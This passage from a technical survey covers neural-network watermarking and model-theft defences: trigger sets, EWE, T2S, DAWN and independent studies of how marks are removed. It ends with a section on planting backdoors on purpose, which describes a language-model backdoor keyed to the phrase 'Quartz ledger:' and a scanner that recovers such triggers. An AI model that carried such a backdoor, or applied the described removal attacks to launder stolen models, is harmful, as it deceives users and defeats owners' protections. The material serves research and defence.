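Another attack reconstructs the trigger pattern from the network and then trains the network to ignore it. On CIFAR-10, this reduced trigger accuracy to 69 percent for the logo and 3 percent for noise. Accuracy was still 94 percent for unrelated images, because they have no added pattern to reconstruct. With worst-case training, unrelated images kept the highest trigger accuracy of the three kinds in 14 of the 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and the logo did better in the other four.

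No theorem supports these results. A single gradient step may miss the worst nearby change to the weights. The training also covers a relative distance of only 0.02 on the CIFAR tasks, whereas the forty steps of fine-tuning moved the weights by 0.14. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that a real thief needs to preserve accuracy but has no distance limit, and they call resistance to nearby changes only a prerequisite for resisting such a thief.

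*T2S* goes beyond a fixed distance by training against a simulated stolen model. It mainly defends against model extraction, but it reports that the mark in an extracted copy also resists later removal attempts.

### Choosing triggers on which nearby models agree

Pautov, Bogdanov and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks*, leave the network unchanged and look for triggers that are already stable:

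1. Blend two held-out images from different classes in random proportions.
2. Keep the blend if the network assigns it to a third class, and use that class as its label.
3. Make 64 copies of the network and add random noise to the weights of each, moving them by a distance of at most 40.
4. Accept the blend as a trigger only if all 64 copies give the same label. Repeat until there are 100 triggers.

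This method is closer to fingerprinting than to watermarking because the owner embeds nothing in the model. However, Pautov and colleagues say the same filter can improve any trigger set.

The paper also gives a probabilistic guarantee. If an image passes all 64 checks, a standard confidence interval puts the share of noisy model copies that agree on it at about 94 percent or more. A lemma extends this to the whole trigger set. With probability at least $(1-\alpha)^n$, a new noisy copy will match at least that share of the triggers on average. With the paper's settings of $\alpha = 0.05$ and $n = 100$, however, this probability is only 0.6 percent. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.0005 would raise it to 95 percent but lower the guaranteed share to about 88 percent.

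A more serious problem is that the confidence interval assumes the owner picks an image before testing it, but this procedure discards images until enough have passed. Suppose 90 percent of noisy copies agreed for each candidate. About one candidate in 850 would still pass all 64 checks, and the claimed 94 percent would be wrong for every trigger in the final set. The owner could fix this by testing the chosen triggers on a fresh batch of noisy copies.

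Even a corrected guarantee would cover only random changes. Bansal and colleagues' certificate holds for every change within its distance, whereas 64 random copies are unlikely to include the harmful directions that Gan and colleagues found. The stolen copies in the main experiments also fell outside the guarantee. Pautov and colleagues trained them on the original model's answers, which put their weights at a distance of about 45 to 82 from the original's. On CIFAR-10, these copies still matched 74 to 85 percent of the triggers on average.

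Independent models trained on CIFAR-10 matched 53 to 58 percent of the trigger labels, because the labels are the owner's network's own answers and other networks often give the same ones. An owner who assumed the 10 percent match rate expected for random labels would accuse nearly every developer who had trained on this dataset. A dishonest accuser would use the same search for images on which many models agree. Pautov and colleagues suggest also checking that unrelated models disagree with the label, which should reduce both problems if the owner tests a wide enough range of models.

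### What the protection costs

The accuracy figures below compare certified training and exponential weighting with unmarked networks, and worst-case training with ordinary marking.

| Method | What the theory guarantees | Change in accuracy (points) | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weighting | Nothing | −0.5 to +0.7 | A second round of training, 20 passes after the first 100 in Gan and colleagues' version |
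| Certified training | A minimum median trigger accuracy after any weight change within a set distance | −0.1 on MNIST, −3.3 on CIFAR-10, −1.1 on CIFAR-100 | About twice the training time, plus thousands of noisy copies to compute the certificate |
| Worst-case training | Nothing | −0.1 to −0.4 on CIFAR-10, −1.1 to −3.0 on the ImageNet subset | Three gradient calculations per update instead of one for an unmarked network |
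| Trigger selection | Average agreement among randomly altered copies, if the owner retests the triggers | None | 64 noisy copies to run on each candidate image |

Worst-case training with unrelated images has the best test results for an owner who expects only query access. Certified training makes more sense if a court is likely to order the suspect to hand over the weights, but even then only as protection against small changes.

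An owner who licenses a model can also influence how customers fine-tune it. Ngo and colleagues propose giving customers part of the original training data to mix with their own, and found that this slows the loss of the mark. The owner doesn't have to reveal the triggers or see the customer's data. A thief has no reason to cooperate, but the method could keep the mark readable in an honest customer's model in case someone later steals it.

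## Training a mark to survive model extraction

Fine-tuning and pruning start from the stolen weights, so some of the mark may survive. A network made by model extraction inherits only the marked model's answers to ordinary inputs, so strengthening the mark in the original weights doesn't help unless it also changes those answers.

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network. Its two inputs lie between 0 and 1, and it should output 1 when they add up to more than 1. As a watermark, it also outputs 1 when the second input is −1, which never happens in ordinary use. The network computes the score

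$$R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2+2) + 1, \qquad R(z) = \max(0, z)$$

and outputs 1 if the score is positive. On ordinary inputs the score simplifies to $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, and at $x_2 = -1$ it is $x_1$, so the network follows both rules. A copy trained on its answers to ordinary inputs learned the score $0.96R(x_1) + 1.08R(x_2) - 1$. That is nearly the same rule for ordinary inputs, but at $x_2 = -1$ the score is at most −0.04 and the watermark has disappeared. The term $R(x_2+2)$ was active in both the ordinary task and the watermark, so sharing a neuron is not enough to carry a mark into the copy.

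A mark can still transfer to the copy if it depends on features that the copy has to learn anyway. Xu and colleagues describe how this works in *Neural Honeytrace*. The marked model gives the target class a slightly higher probability on ordinary images that resemble the triggers. The thief's network learns this gradual relationship from the model's answers and extends it to the triggers, which it has never seen.

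### Entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues' method, EWE, trains the network to represent marked images and ordinary images of the target class in the same way. The owner proceeds as follows:

1. Take images from a source class, add a small pattern such as a white square, and label them all with a different target class. Place the pattern where it most affects the entanglement term defined below.
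2. Optionally adjust the marked images so that an unmarked network is less likely to put them in the target class, which reduces false positives.
3. Train the network on several ordinary batches, using only the ordinary loss.
4. Train it on one batch that combines marked images with genuine images of the target class, adding the entanglement term to the loss. Return to step 3 until training converges.

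The entanglement term is the soft nearest-neighbour loss. Let $x_i$ be the activations that image $i$ produces in one layer, and let $y_i$ record whether the image is marked or genuine. For a batch of $N$ images,

$$\mathrm{SNNL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-\|x_i - x_k\|^2/T}}$$

Each exponential measures how close two images are, and the temperature $T$ sets how quickly closeness fades with distance. The fraction is the share of an image's total closeness that comes from its own group. If the groups form separate clusters, it is near 1 and the loss is near 0. If two equally large groups are thoroughly mixed, it is near one half and the loss is near $\log 2$. Jia and colleagues want the groups to mix, so they subtract the term, summed over the layers $l$, from the ordinary loss $L_{CE}$:

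$$L = L_{CE} - \kappa \sum_{l} \mathrm{SNNL}_l$$

The weight $\kappa$ sets the balance between a durable mark and an accurate model. When $\kappa = 0$, the network puts marked images in their own cluster. A nonzero $\kappa$ makes these images overlap with the target class, so a copy that learns to recognise that class tends to assign the marked images to it too.

In the main tests, the thief knew the network's architecture and had the owner's training images without their labels. The thief queried the network with every image, which took 50,000 queries for CIFAR-10. The baseline in the table is a network trained with $\kappa = 0$. All trigger accuracies exclude the share that unmarked networks also match.

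| Task | Accuracy, baseline → EWE (%) | Trigger accuracy, EWE original (%) | Trigger accuracy, baseline copy (%) | Trigger accuracy, EWE copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.03 → 98.91 | 99.9 | 0.3 | 65.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.48 → 90.31 | 87.8 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 91.64 → 88.33 | 94.2 | 5.7 | 24.6 |
| Spoken commands | 98.11 → 97.50 | 96.5 | 3.6 | 41.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.82 → 85.41 | 25.7 | 7.8 | 18.7 |
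| CIFAR-100 | 54.11 → 53.85 | 67.9 | 8.3 | 21.6 |

On average, copies kept 38 percent trigger accuracy instead of 6 percent, and the original lost 0.81 percentage points of accuracy. The method works best on small networks and simple tasks. ResNets have shortcuts that pass a layer's input directly to a later layer, which makes it harder to mix the two groups. On CIFAR-10, even the marked original matched only about a quarter of the triggers.

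Jia and colleagues calculate that fewer than 100 queries are enough to claim ownership of any of these copies with 95 percent confidence, but 95 percent is a weak standard for an accusation. The CIFAR-10 results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points around an average of 19, so some copies probably carried almost no mark.

A thief can also train the copy to separate the two groups again. Jia and colleagues tested a thief who knew every detail of the scheme except the source and target classes. On Fashion-MNIST, trigger accuracy fell from 49 to 23 percent when the thief guessed the classes wrong and to 6 percent when the thief guessed right. Fashion-MNIST's ten classes give 90 source-target pairs, so trying them all would take a lot of training.

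### Triggers built from ordinary features

EWE still adds an unusual pattern to its images. Lv, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MEA-Defender*, make triggers entirely from things the classifier already knows. They might paste part of an airplane photograph into a photograph of a car and label the result "bird". Besides the ordinary loss, training uses three terms:

- The first keeps the network's output on a trigger close to its outputs on ordinary airplanes and cars.
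- The second penalises any answer other than "bird".
- The third teaches the network to answer "airplane" or "car" when somebody combines the same two classes in another way, which makes the mark harder to discover.

The first two terms conflict, because an output typical of airplanes and cars does not favour "bird". Lv and colleagues found no fixed weights that balanced the terms well, so they use an algorithm that recalculates the weights from the terms' gradients during training.

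Lv and colleagues tested several extraction attacks, including Knockoff, in which the thief queries the model with natural images and trains a copy on the answers. CIFAR-10 copies matched 84 to 98 percent of the triggers, depending on the attack, and 55 to 75 percent when the copy had a different architecture from the original. They accept an ownership claim when the match rate is above 30 percent, a threshold they chose after testing many marked and unmarked models.

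MEA-Defender's effect on accuracy is disputed. Hu and colleagues measured a loss of 17.7 points on CIFAR-10, but Xu and colleagues trained a model with it that was 90.1 percent accurate, about a point below the best model in their comparison. *T2S* reports that Lv and colleagues' released code produced lower trigger accuracy than most of their published figures.

*Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) widens the region around each trigger in which the network gives the assigned label. During training, the method repeatedly alters the triggers in the direction that most weakens the network's prediction of this label, and trains the network to keep predicting it. A copy that reproduces the original's decision boundaries should then give the triggers the same labels.

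*Class-feature Watermark* (2025) identifies a weakness in marks that give an ordinary image and its altered version different labels. Training has to create a decision boundary between the two, and a thief can target that boundary. A removal attack that does this cut trigger accuracy by at least 88.79 percent across existing schemes. The paper instead proposes grouping images from outside the model's task into a synthetic class, so that no trigger has an ordinary counterpart with a different label. Extracted copies kept a trigger accuracy of at least 70.15 percent after the removal attack.

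### Rehearsing the theft

*T2S*, short for "Tuning to Survive", simulates model extraction during training and changes the model until the simulated copy carries the mark. The owner starts with a marked model with weights $\theta_T$ and an unmarked network with weights $\theta_S$, which stands in for the stolen copy. Each round has two steps.

In the first, the simulated copy learns from the marked model's answers on a batch of ordinary images:

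$$\theta_S' = \theta_S - \lambda\, \nabla_{\theta_S} L_{KD}(\theta_T, \theta_S)$$

$L_{KD}$ measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the model's, and $\lambda$ is the learning rate. In the second step, the owner tests the updated copy on the triggers and adjusts the marked model to improve the copy's result:

$$\theta_T \leftarrow \theta_T - \mu\, \nabla_{\theta_T}\big[L_W(\theta_S') + \alpha L(\theta_T)\big]$$

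Here $L_W$ is the copy's loss on the triggers, $L$ is the marked model's ordinary loss, $\mu$ is another learning rate, and $\alpha$ sets how much ordinary accuracy counts. The copy's new weights depend on the marked model only through its outputs on ordinary images. The second step therefore changes those outputs so that a network trained on them also learns the triggers.

Like *T2S*, the earlier method SSW simulates a stolen copy, but it uses that copy to adjust the triggers, while *T2S* keeps them fixed. Unmarked networks may also give the expected outputs on the adjusted triggers, so SSW needs additional unmarked networks to check the triggers against.

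The tests used 500 triggers and the Knockoff attack with 50,000 queries. The thief received either full probabilities or only labels.

| Dataset | Accuracy, unmarked → marked (%) | Trigger accuracy, copy from probabilities (%) | Trigger accuracy, copy from labels (%) | Trigger accuracy, unmarked networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.05 → 89.54 | 99.9 | 97.6 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.28 → 70.02 | 95.4 | 68.7 | 0.1 |
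| Tiny-ImageNet | 50.15 → 50.01 | 93.9 | 90.4 | 0.2 |

Trigger accuracy was at least 99 percent against an attack that sends 20 million synthetic queries and needs no real images. The accuracy losses are small partly because the classes were well chosen. On CIFAR-10, the default setting labels altered trucks as frogs. Across all pairs of classes, the marked model's accuracy averaged 88.34 percent, about 1.7 points below an unmarked model's. Copies still matched 99 percent of the triggers on average, with a low of 78 percent when the owner labelled altered cats as dogs.

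The simulation matters more than the type of trigger. Without it, copies of CIFAR-10 models matched 52 percent of triggers from outside the task, 31 percent of blends of two classes and 4 percent of the default triggers. The simulation raised each of these rates to at least 94 percent. Resembling ordinary data therefore did not by itself make triggers transfer better, although the blends in this test lacked Lv and colleagues' extra training terms.

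A thief who also has correct labels can weaken the mark. In a CIFAR-10 test that trained a smaller network on both the model's outputs and the true labels, trigger accuracy fell to 74 percent. For the owner, the most demanding step is computing gradients through the copy's update. With batches of 100 images, one pass through CIFAR-10 took about seven minutes and 4.9 GB of memory on a single graphics card, and the method needs only a few passes.

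### Marking the answers instead of the model

*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) leaves the model unmarked and places a component between it and the customers that makes a small share of the answers wrong. When a thief trains a copy on these answers, the copy memorises the wrong ones, so the thief unknowingly plants the trigger set in it.

For each query $x$, the component computes a keyed hash, $\mathrm{HMAC}(K, x)$, with the owner's secret key $K$. The hash is 256 bits long and looks random to anyone without the key. If the first half, read as a number, is below $r \cdot 2^{128}$, the component alters the answer, so $r$ is the share of queries with wrong answers. The second half determines how the component shuffles the most probable classes. The same input always gets the same answer, so customers cannot find the altered answers by repeating a query or comparing results with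 each other.

A thief could instead send slightly different versions of an image, because any change produces a new hash. Szyller and colleagues therefore propose hashing a coarse summary of the model's internal activations, which small changes to the image rarely affect. They tested this on handwritten digits but did not use it in their extraction experiments.

The owner chooses $r$ by estimating how many queries a thief needs to copy the model. Szyller and colleagues assumed a million customers, each with a separate trigger set, and accepted a claim if a suspect model matched more than half of one customer's set. To keep the overall chance of an accidental match below $2^{-64}$, they needed 109 triggers for ten classes. If extraction takes 100,000 queries, the owner must answer about 0.11 percent of them incorrectly. The highest share in their tests was 0.43 percent, for a digit classifier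 that a thief could copy with 25,600 queries. If 5,000 queries were enough, the share would be about 2.2 percent.

Honest customers get wrong answers at the same rate as thieves, and repeating a query doesn't correct the answer. The average loss of accuracy is small, but a wrong answer could still be serious, such as in medical diagnosis. In return, the owner learns which customer's queries went into a copy. A thief who divides the queries among many accounts leaves fewer triggers in each, so the owner has to raise $r$.

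Copies made with Knockoff and 100,000 ImageNet photographs matched 100 percent of the triggers on CIFAR-10 and 94 percent on Caltech-256. But the copies have again memorised the triggers, and a second extraction removes them. When the thief extracted a new network from the CIFAR-10 copy with another 100,000 images, trigger accuracy fell to 12 percent and ordinary accuracy fell from 88.4 to 84.9 percent. On Caltech-256, the second extraction lowered ordinary accuracy by only one more point. Szyller and colleagues acknowledge that DAWN cannot stop a thief with unlimited natural images. The *T2S* mark survived the same kind of attack because the first copy's answers to ordinary images also carry it. Its trigger accuracy was 99.9 percent after a second extraction on CIFAR-10.

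DAWN gives no protection if somebody steals the weights. The altered answers come from the added component, so the weights contain no mark. An owner who fears both extraction and weight theft would also need to train a trigger set into the model.

*Neural Honeytrace* also changes answers without retraining the model, but it chooses them by content. For each query, it compares the model's internal features with those of the owner's triggers, which are blends of ordinary images, and computes a similarity $s$ between 0 and 1. It then mixes the model's raw class scores $z$ with typical scores for the target class, $z_{\text{ref}}$:

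$$z_{\text{mix}} = (1 - s^{a})\, z + s^{a}\, z_{\text{ref}}, \qquad a > 1$$

It also replaces the answer with the target class with probability $s^{b}$, where $b > 1$. This passes the mark to models trained only on the returned labels, because over many similar queries, the share answered with the target label rises with similarity. The owner can change or remove the mark at any time, but, as with DAWN, the mark is absent if a thief copies the weights directly.

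The altered answers also make the copies worse. On photographs of 200 bird species, the Knockoff copy was 43 percent accurate, compared with 73 to 74 percent for copies of models protected by other schemes. The protected model itself was 80 percent accurate on its test images, about two points below the EWE and MEA-Defender models. The thieves in this test queried the model with general photographs from ImageNet, so honest customers who send unusual images may also get noticeably worse answers.

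### Thieves who expect a mark

Xu and colleagues compared four of these methods on CIFAR-10. They used the plain Knockoff attack, a smoothing attack that averages the model's answers over several altered versions of each image, and an attack that uses only labels. The table gives the copy's accuracy on the trigger set.

| Method | Plain attack (%) | Smoothing (%) | Labels only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
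| DAWN | 49.1 | 6.5 | 49.4 |
| EWE | 39.9 | 2.1 | 8.9 |
| MEA-Defender | 61.8 | 15.6 | 40.8 |
| *Neural Honeytrace* | 65.0 | 68.8 | 47.8 |

Smoothing nearly erased the DAWN and EWE marks, and the copies lost little accuracy. Xu and colleagues describe their version of DAWN as random relabelling, so it may have lacked the safeguard against altered images. They were also promoting *Neural Honeytrace*, whose result dropped to 29 percent when the thief queried with the model's training images. *T2S* was not part of this comparison. Its tests did not include smoothing, but they confirmed that EWE is weak when the thief sees only labels, with a trigger accuracy of 0.6 percent.

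There is less evidence on false positives. DAWN's calculation assumes that an innocent model matches each trigger at random, but a dishonest accuser can make that assumption false. Xu and colleagues' figures exclude triggers that unprotected models match, so they do not show how common such matches are. The 0.3 percent for *T2S* on CIFAR-10 is an average over five runs. EWE, MEA-Defender, *Neural Honeytrace* and *T2S* give their triggers a single target label, so the exact binomial test does not apply. An owner would need measurements from many independent models instead.

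## How long trigger marks last in independent tests

Most figures on how well these marks survive come from the schemes' inventors, who choose both the mark and the attack. Five studies from 2019 to 2025 put several schemes through the same tests and generally found the marks weaker than the inventors had reported.

In 2019, Shafieinejad and colleagues tested the logo and noise triggers of Zhang and colleagues and the abstract-image triggers of Adi and colleagues. *Neural Network Laundering* (Aiken, Kim and Woo, 2020) also tested Zhang and colleagues' unrelated-image triggers. Lee and colleagues marked 55 networks, pairing each of 11 schemes with each of five image tasks. *SoK* covers 11 schemes, eight of which an owner can check through queries. Ngo and colleagues compared five schemes, including EWE, certified training and worst-case training. In the table, "modifier" means whoever changes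 the copy, whether a thief or an honest customer.

| Study | Tasks | What the modifier had | Accuracy loss allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafieinejad and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Half the training images, with labels from the marked model; no knowledge of the scheme | No fixed limit; up to 3.7 points lost | All six marks counted as removed |
| Aiken and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | The weights and 0.6 percent of the training data (10.8 percent for Adi and colleagues' marks); no knowledge of the scheme | No fixed limit; 1.6 to 7.1 points lost | All eight marks counted as removed |
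| Lee and colleagues | Five image tasks | The weights, half the test set and images from other datasets; no knowledge of the scheme in the results shown here | 5 points | Below 80 percent trigger accuracy: 36 of 55 networks after fine-tuning, 26 after extraction, 7 after pruning |
| *SoK* | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | The weights and a third of the training data, or all the images for extraction; knowledge of the scheme but not its settings; unlimited computing time | 5 points | No scheme survived every attack |
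| Ngo and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | The weights and 30 percent of the training data; no special attempt to remove the mark | No limit | Every scheme lost trigger accuracy |

### Fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation

Ngo and colleagues' study comes closest to what an honest customer does. They planted 200 triggers in each network, then fine-tuned it for 50 passes at a learning rate of 0.0001, 0.0005 or 0.001. Trigger accuracy fell under all five schemes, including certified training, whose guarantee covers only small changes to the weights. No scheme was consistently best across kinds of trigger, learning rates and labels. ROWBACK lost the most accuracy in the majority of cases. Two of the researchers had devised it, so the comparison doesn't seem to favour their own work.

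The scores also rose and fell from one pass to the next, especially with noise triggers, so an owner's result can depend on which version of a model the customer released.

Ngo and colleagues restored some of the lost marks by retraining on the owner's original data. After fine-tuning at the lowest rate, this raised trigger accuracy under every scheme for three of the four kinds of trigger. To use this as evidence, an owner needs the suspect model's weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune it. They also proposed mixing the owner's data into a customer's fine-tuning, which was less successful. It helped ResNets, most clearly those marked with EWE, but not vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), whose marks sometimes faded faster.

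Pruning did less damage. Lee and colleagues zeroed up to 80 percent of the weights, smallest first, and reported the pruning level that weakened the mark most while keeping the network within the accuracy limit. Seven networks fell below 80 percent trigger accuracy, but three of them were EWE networks that had been below it before pruning. The test was fairly mild because it pruned only fully connected layers, and a ResNet has just one.

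Of the five studies, only *SoK* tests quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to make a model smaller. On ImageNet, EWE survived quantisation and every other direct change to the weights. Quantisation involves no training on new data, so it should usually disturb a mark less than fine-tuning, although very coarse rounding could still erase one. A service may also compress or smooth the images it receives. In *SoK*, such processing often lowered trigger accuracy without removing the mark, but some forms defeated noise and abstract-image triggers on CIFAR-10, though not on ImageNet.

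### Deliberate removal

A thief who expects a mark can do much more damage to it. Shafieinejad and colleagues trained new networks on the marked models' answers. On MNIST, the copies matched fewer than 10 percent of the triggers for all three kinds of mark and lost at most 0.3 points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the copies matched 8.1 percent of the logo triggers, 3.4 percent of the noise triggers and 20 percent of the abstract images.

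Starting from the stolen weights was faster. On CIFAR-10 it took 20 to 33 minutes, compared with 112 to 178 minutes to train the marked networks. These times make the attack look easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers used trigger accuracy to decide when to stop. A thief doesn't have the triggers and has to guess when to stop.

Aiken and colleagues show how much the choice of attack matters. Zhang and colleagues had pruned 90 percent of the weights in a CIFAR-10 network with a logo mark. Trigger accuracy was still 99.5 percent afterward, while ordinary accuracy fell from 78.4 to 64.9 percent. Aiken and colleagues attacked their own version of the network with a method designed to find and erase backdoors, using about a thirtieth as much data. Trigger accuracy fell to 1.4 percent, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 90.2 to 87.7 percent.

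Removing Adi and colleagues' abstract-image mark lowered accuracy by 3.3 points if the owner had added the mark to a finished model and by 7.1 points if the owner had trained with it from the start. This agrees with Adi and colleagues' finding that marks planted from the start last longer. Aiken and colleagues argue that a thief may accept such a loss, because the copy is still useful if it beats any model the thief could train on the same small dataset.

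*SoK*, the broadest test, similarly found that every scheme could be defeated by at least one attack. These attacks lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they lowered it by 3 points for EWE and at most 2 for the other schemes. No single published attack removed every mark, but combinations of attacks did. Extraction was the most effective type of attack overall, but successfully copying an ImageNet model required at least 500,000 images, about 40 percent of the training set.

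In more recent tests, too, trigger marks often do not survive extraction. In Ngo and colleagues' extraction test, ResNet copies matched no more than 19.5 percent of the triggers when the owner had used Adi and colleagues' training method. With EWE, they matched 65 to 69 percent for three kinds of trigger but only 8.5 percent for images with added text. With worst-case training and unrelated images as triggers, vision transformer copies matched 96.5 percent, compared with 40.5 percent for ResNet copies.

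Some of these matches may be accidental. The unrelated images were house numbers, all labeled "airplane". Aiken and colleagues found that an unmarked CIFAR-10 network could classify up to 52 percent of handwritten 1s as airplanes.

The 2026 extraction results from Poursiami and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues fit the same pattern. Neither group invented the marks that failed, but both were promoting alternatives, so they had some reason to make the older schemes look weak.

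### When a mark counts as removed

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network marked with 100 abstract images and random labels, and it still returned the assigned label for 60 of them. When Shafieinejad and colleagues extracted a copy of such a network, the copy did so for 20. Whether the mark counts as having survived depends on how many matches the verification rule requires.

| Rule | Matches needed | Verdict on 60 matches | Verdict on 20 matches |
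|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues' Verify | 94 | Removed | Removed |
| Lee and colleagues' highest threshold | 80 | Removed | Removed |
| Binomial test at α = 0.001 | 21 | Present | Removed |
| *SoK* | 16 | Present | Present |
| Aiken and colleagues | 13 | Present | Present |

The probability that an independent model would match 60 or more triggers is about $2 \times 10^{-34}$, so 60 matches are overwhelming evidence even though the mark is badly damaged. Twenty matches are suggestive but too weak to support a serious accusation.

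Lee and colleagues considered it difficult to set a minimum trigger accuracy, so they reported results for thresholds from 10 to 80 percent. Fine-tuning defeated the marks in 19 of the 55 networks at the lowest threshold and in 36 at the highest. The 80 percent threshold is a poor measure of survival for some schemes. EWE's trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10, for example, was only 15.5 percent before any attack, so its mark already fell below that threshold.

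Thresholds based on unmarked networks can disagree too. For unrelated images on CIFAR-10, *SoK* sets the threshold at 15 percent, and Aiken and colleagues set it at 52 percent. A network that matched 40 percent of the trigger labels would therefore count as stolen only under the *SoK* threshold. *SoK* uses 30 fully trained networks and assumes that their scores follow a normal distribution, whereas Aiken and colleagues took the highest score they saw while an unmarked network was still training. The 15 percent threshold is probably too low for triggers that share one label, because an independent network may put most of them in the same class. The 52 percent threshold may come from a half-trained network that nobody would release.

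### Why inventors report longer survival

Learning rate is a large part of the explanation. Adi and colleagues used low rates, as did DeepSigns, while Hu and colleagues used a much higher one. But rates are comparable only between runs that use the same training algorithm. Lee and colleagues and Ngo and colleagues used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, so a rate of 0.0005 in their tests does not necessarily change the model less than 0.001 in someone else's.

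The number of passes alone is a limited guide to how long a mark lasts. The blind watermark lost far more in ten passes by Lee and colleagues, who used different data, than in 100 by its inventors. In another of their tests, on road signs, leaving out one group of training images changed the trigger accuracy of an unrelated-image mark from 99.8 to 0 percent. More data does not always make an attack stronger, and a mark that survives one dataset may fail on another.

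Knowing the scheme often helps the thief too. Lee and colleagues gave some of their simulated thieves the method for making triggers, but not the triggers. On CIFAR-10, knowing the method lowered trigger accuracy after fine-tuning from 99 to 4 percent for noise and from 99 to 17 percent for unrelated images. With logos on road signs, thieves who knew the method did worse because their imitation logos were poor. Trigger accuracy was 54 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for thieves who didn't know it.

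Shafieinejad and colleagues found that marks disappeared more completely from models with higher ordinary accuracy, probably because a copy learns the ordinary task from them more cleanly. Testing a mark on a poorly trained network can therefore make it look stronger. This may have contributed to the 96.5 percent that Ngo and colleagues measured on vision transformers, since an unmarked network of that type was only 77 percent accurate.

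Independent tests can make marks look easier to remove than they are in practice. In *SoK*, the thief chooses the best settings knowing how each one performed against the mark. A real thief can't make that comparison and might stop too early, or keep going and lose more accuracy than necessary. These studies show that a mark can be removed with little loss of accuracy, but a thief without that knowledge would often lose more.

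### Refusing to answer

A thief who screens out the owner's queries doesn't have to alter the mark. Lee and colleagues could separate triggers from ordinary images with at least 85 percent accuracy for 38 of their 55 networks. Unlike removal, screening leaves the mark in the weights, where the owner could find it if a court ordered access.

The triggers that are hardest to detect do not last the longest. Namba and Sakuma's relabelled photographs were among the hardest to detect, but at most 6 percent of them still worked after fine-tuning on MNIST, road signs and CIFAR-10. On all five tasks, more than 92 percent of the unrelated images still worked after fine-tuning. The detector recognised these unrelated images about 98 percent of the time on MNIST and road signs, but did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10.

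Lee and colleagues recommend ordinary-looking triggers that all share one label. Ordinary-looking triggers help against screening, but the team's own results give little reason to expect them to survive fine-tuning. A shared label seems to help triggers survive, but it rules out the exact binomial test.

### What an owner can expect today

If a customer prunes or quantises a licensed model, or fine-tunes it gently, the owner can reasonably expect enough triggers to survive for a statistical test. The owner should check this before release by making the same changes to a private copy and counting the matches. With 100 randomly labelled triggers and ten classes, a copy can lose almost 80 percent of its triggers and still pass at $\alpha = 0.001$. The effect of heavier fine-tuning is much less predictable. An owner who tests several releases of a product also has to correct for the extra chances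 of an accidental match.

The owner should assume that a thief who has the weights and some suitable data, and who expects a mark, can remove it. The owner can still use the mark to catch people who copy a model without trying to remove it, and they may be most of the people who copy models.

Extraction defeats a plain trigger set even if the thief knows nothing about watermarks. An owner worried about extraction needs a scheme designed to survive it. The near-perfect figures for *T2S* are its inventors' own results, which other groups have yet to reproduce. If the suspect service screens its queries, a low score is weak evidence that the model is not a copy. The owner can then try triggers closer to ordinary data, if the model already contains some, or seek access to the weights.

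## Security and auditing costs of planting a backdoor on purpose

When an owner watermarks a model, every honest customer also receives the watermark. It usually reduces accuracy only slightly. The bigger problem is that somebody else may learn the triggers and use them, and the size of that risk depends mostly on whether the triggers are memorised or share a pattern.

### What a leaked trigger can do

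If a stranger obtains all 100 abstract images in a road-sign classifier's trigger set, they know at most 100 inputs with planted answers. None of the images is a road sign, so a car would encounter one only if somebody printed it and put it beside the road. Doing so would achieve little, because an attacker who wants the car to detect a stop sign could print a normal stop sign instead. The network may also give planted answers on near copies of the images, but customers have no reason to submit the images or the copies.

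If the watermark's trigger is a pattern like the sticker in *BadNets*, an outsider who learns it can put it on any stop sign, and every car that runs the model may misread that sign as a speed limit sign.

For a classifier that labels chest scans "healthy" or "diseased", the harm from a leaked trigger depends on the kind of trigger. If the triggers are 100 relabelled scans, the watermark causes a wrong diagnosis only when somebody submits one of them. If the trigger is a pattern, a leak lets anyone who can edit a scan before it reaches the model choose the diagnosis. A pattern can also be activated by accident. Radiographers add text to images, so an owner who used a logo such as "TEST" would have to check that ordinary text does not activate the backdoor.

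Customers also have to trust the owner not to exploit the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a firm to train its loan classifier. The firm keeps a backdoor key and sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, which changes the last digits of the requested amount so that the bank approves the loan. An owner with a pattern trigger could similarly manipulate the output of every licensed copy by adding the pattern to an input.

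### How the secret gets out

Triggers are most predictably exposed in a dispute, because the ordinary test shows them to the judge and often to the suspect. Exposing a memorised set loses the owner some evidence, but a single image containing a logo trigger reveals the pattern and makes every licensed copy still in use vulnerable. The owner should then expect to replace those copies. Zero-knowledge verification would avoid the exposure, but it needs the suspect's weights.

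Staff who train the model or run the tests also know the secret trigger. An employee can memorise a trigger that is a word with a set colour and position, but would have to copy a file to steal a set of 100 trigger images.

Anyone with the weights can also try to reconstruct a trigger, and recent work has extended this from image classifiers to language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of such a trigger. A model is trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, except in some examples where the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question and the target answer agrees with the user. After training, the model accepts a user's suggestion that the capital of Peru is Quito if the phrase is present.

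Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner built at Microsoft that recovers such phrases without knowing the trigger or the response. It relies on the tendency of these models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor:

1. Give the model only the formatting marks that normally precede a user's message and let it continue, 510 times with different sampling settings. The outputs often contain the planted examples.
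2. Collect the strings that recur across the outputs.
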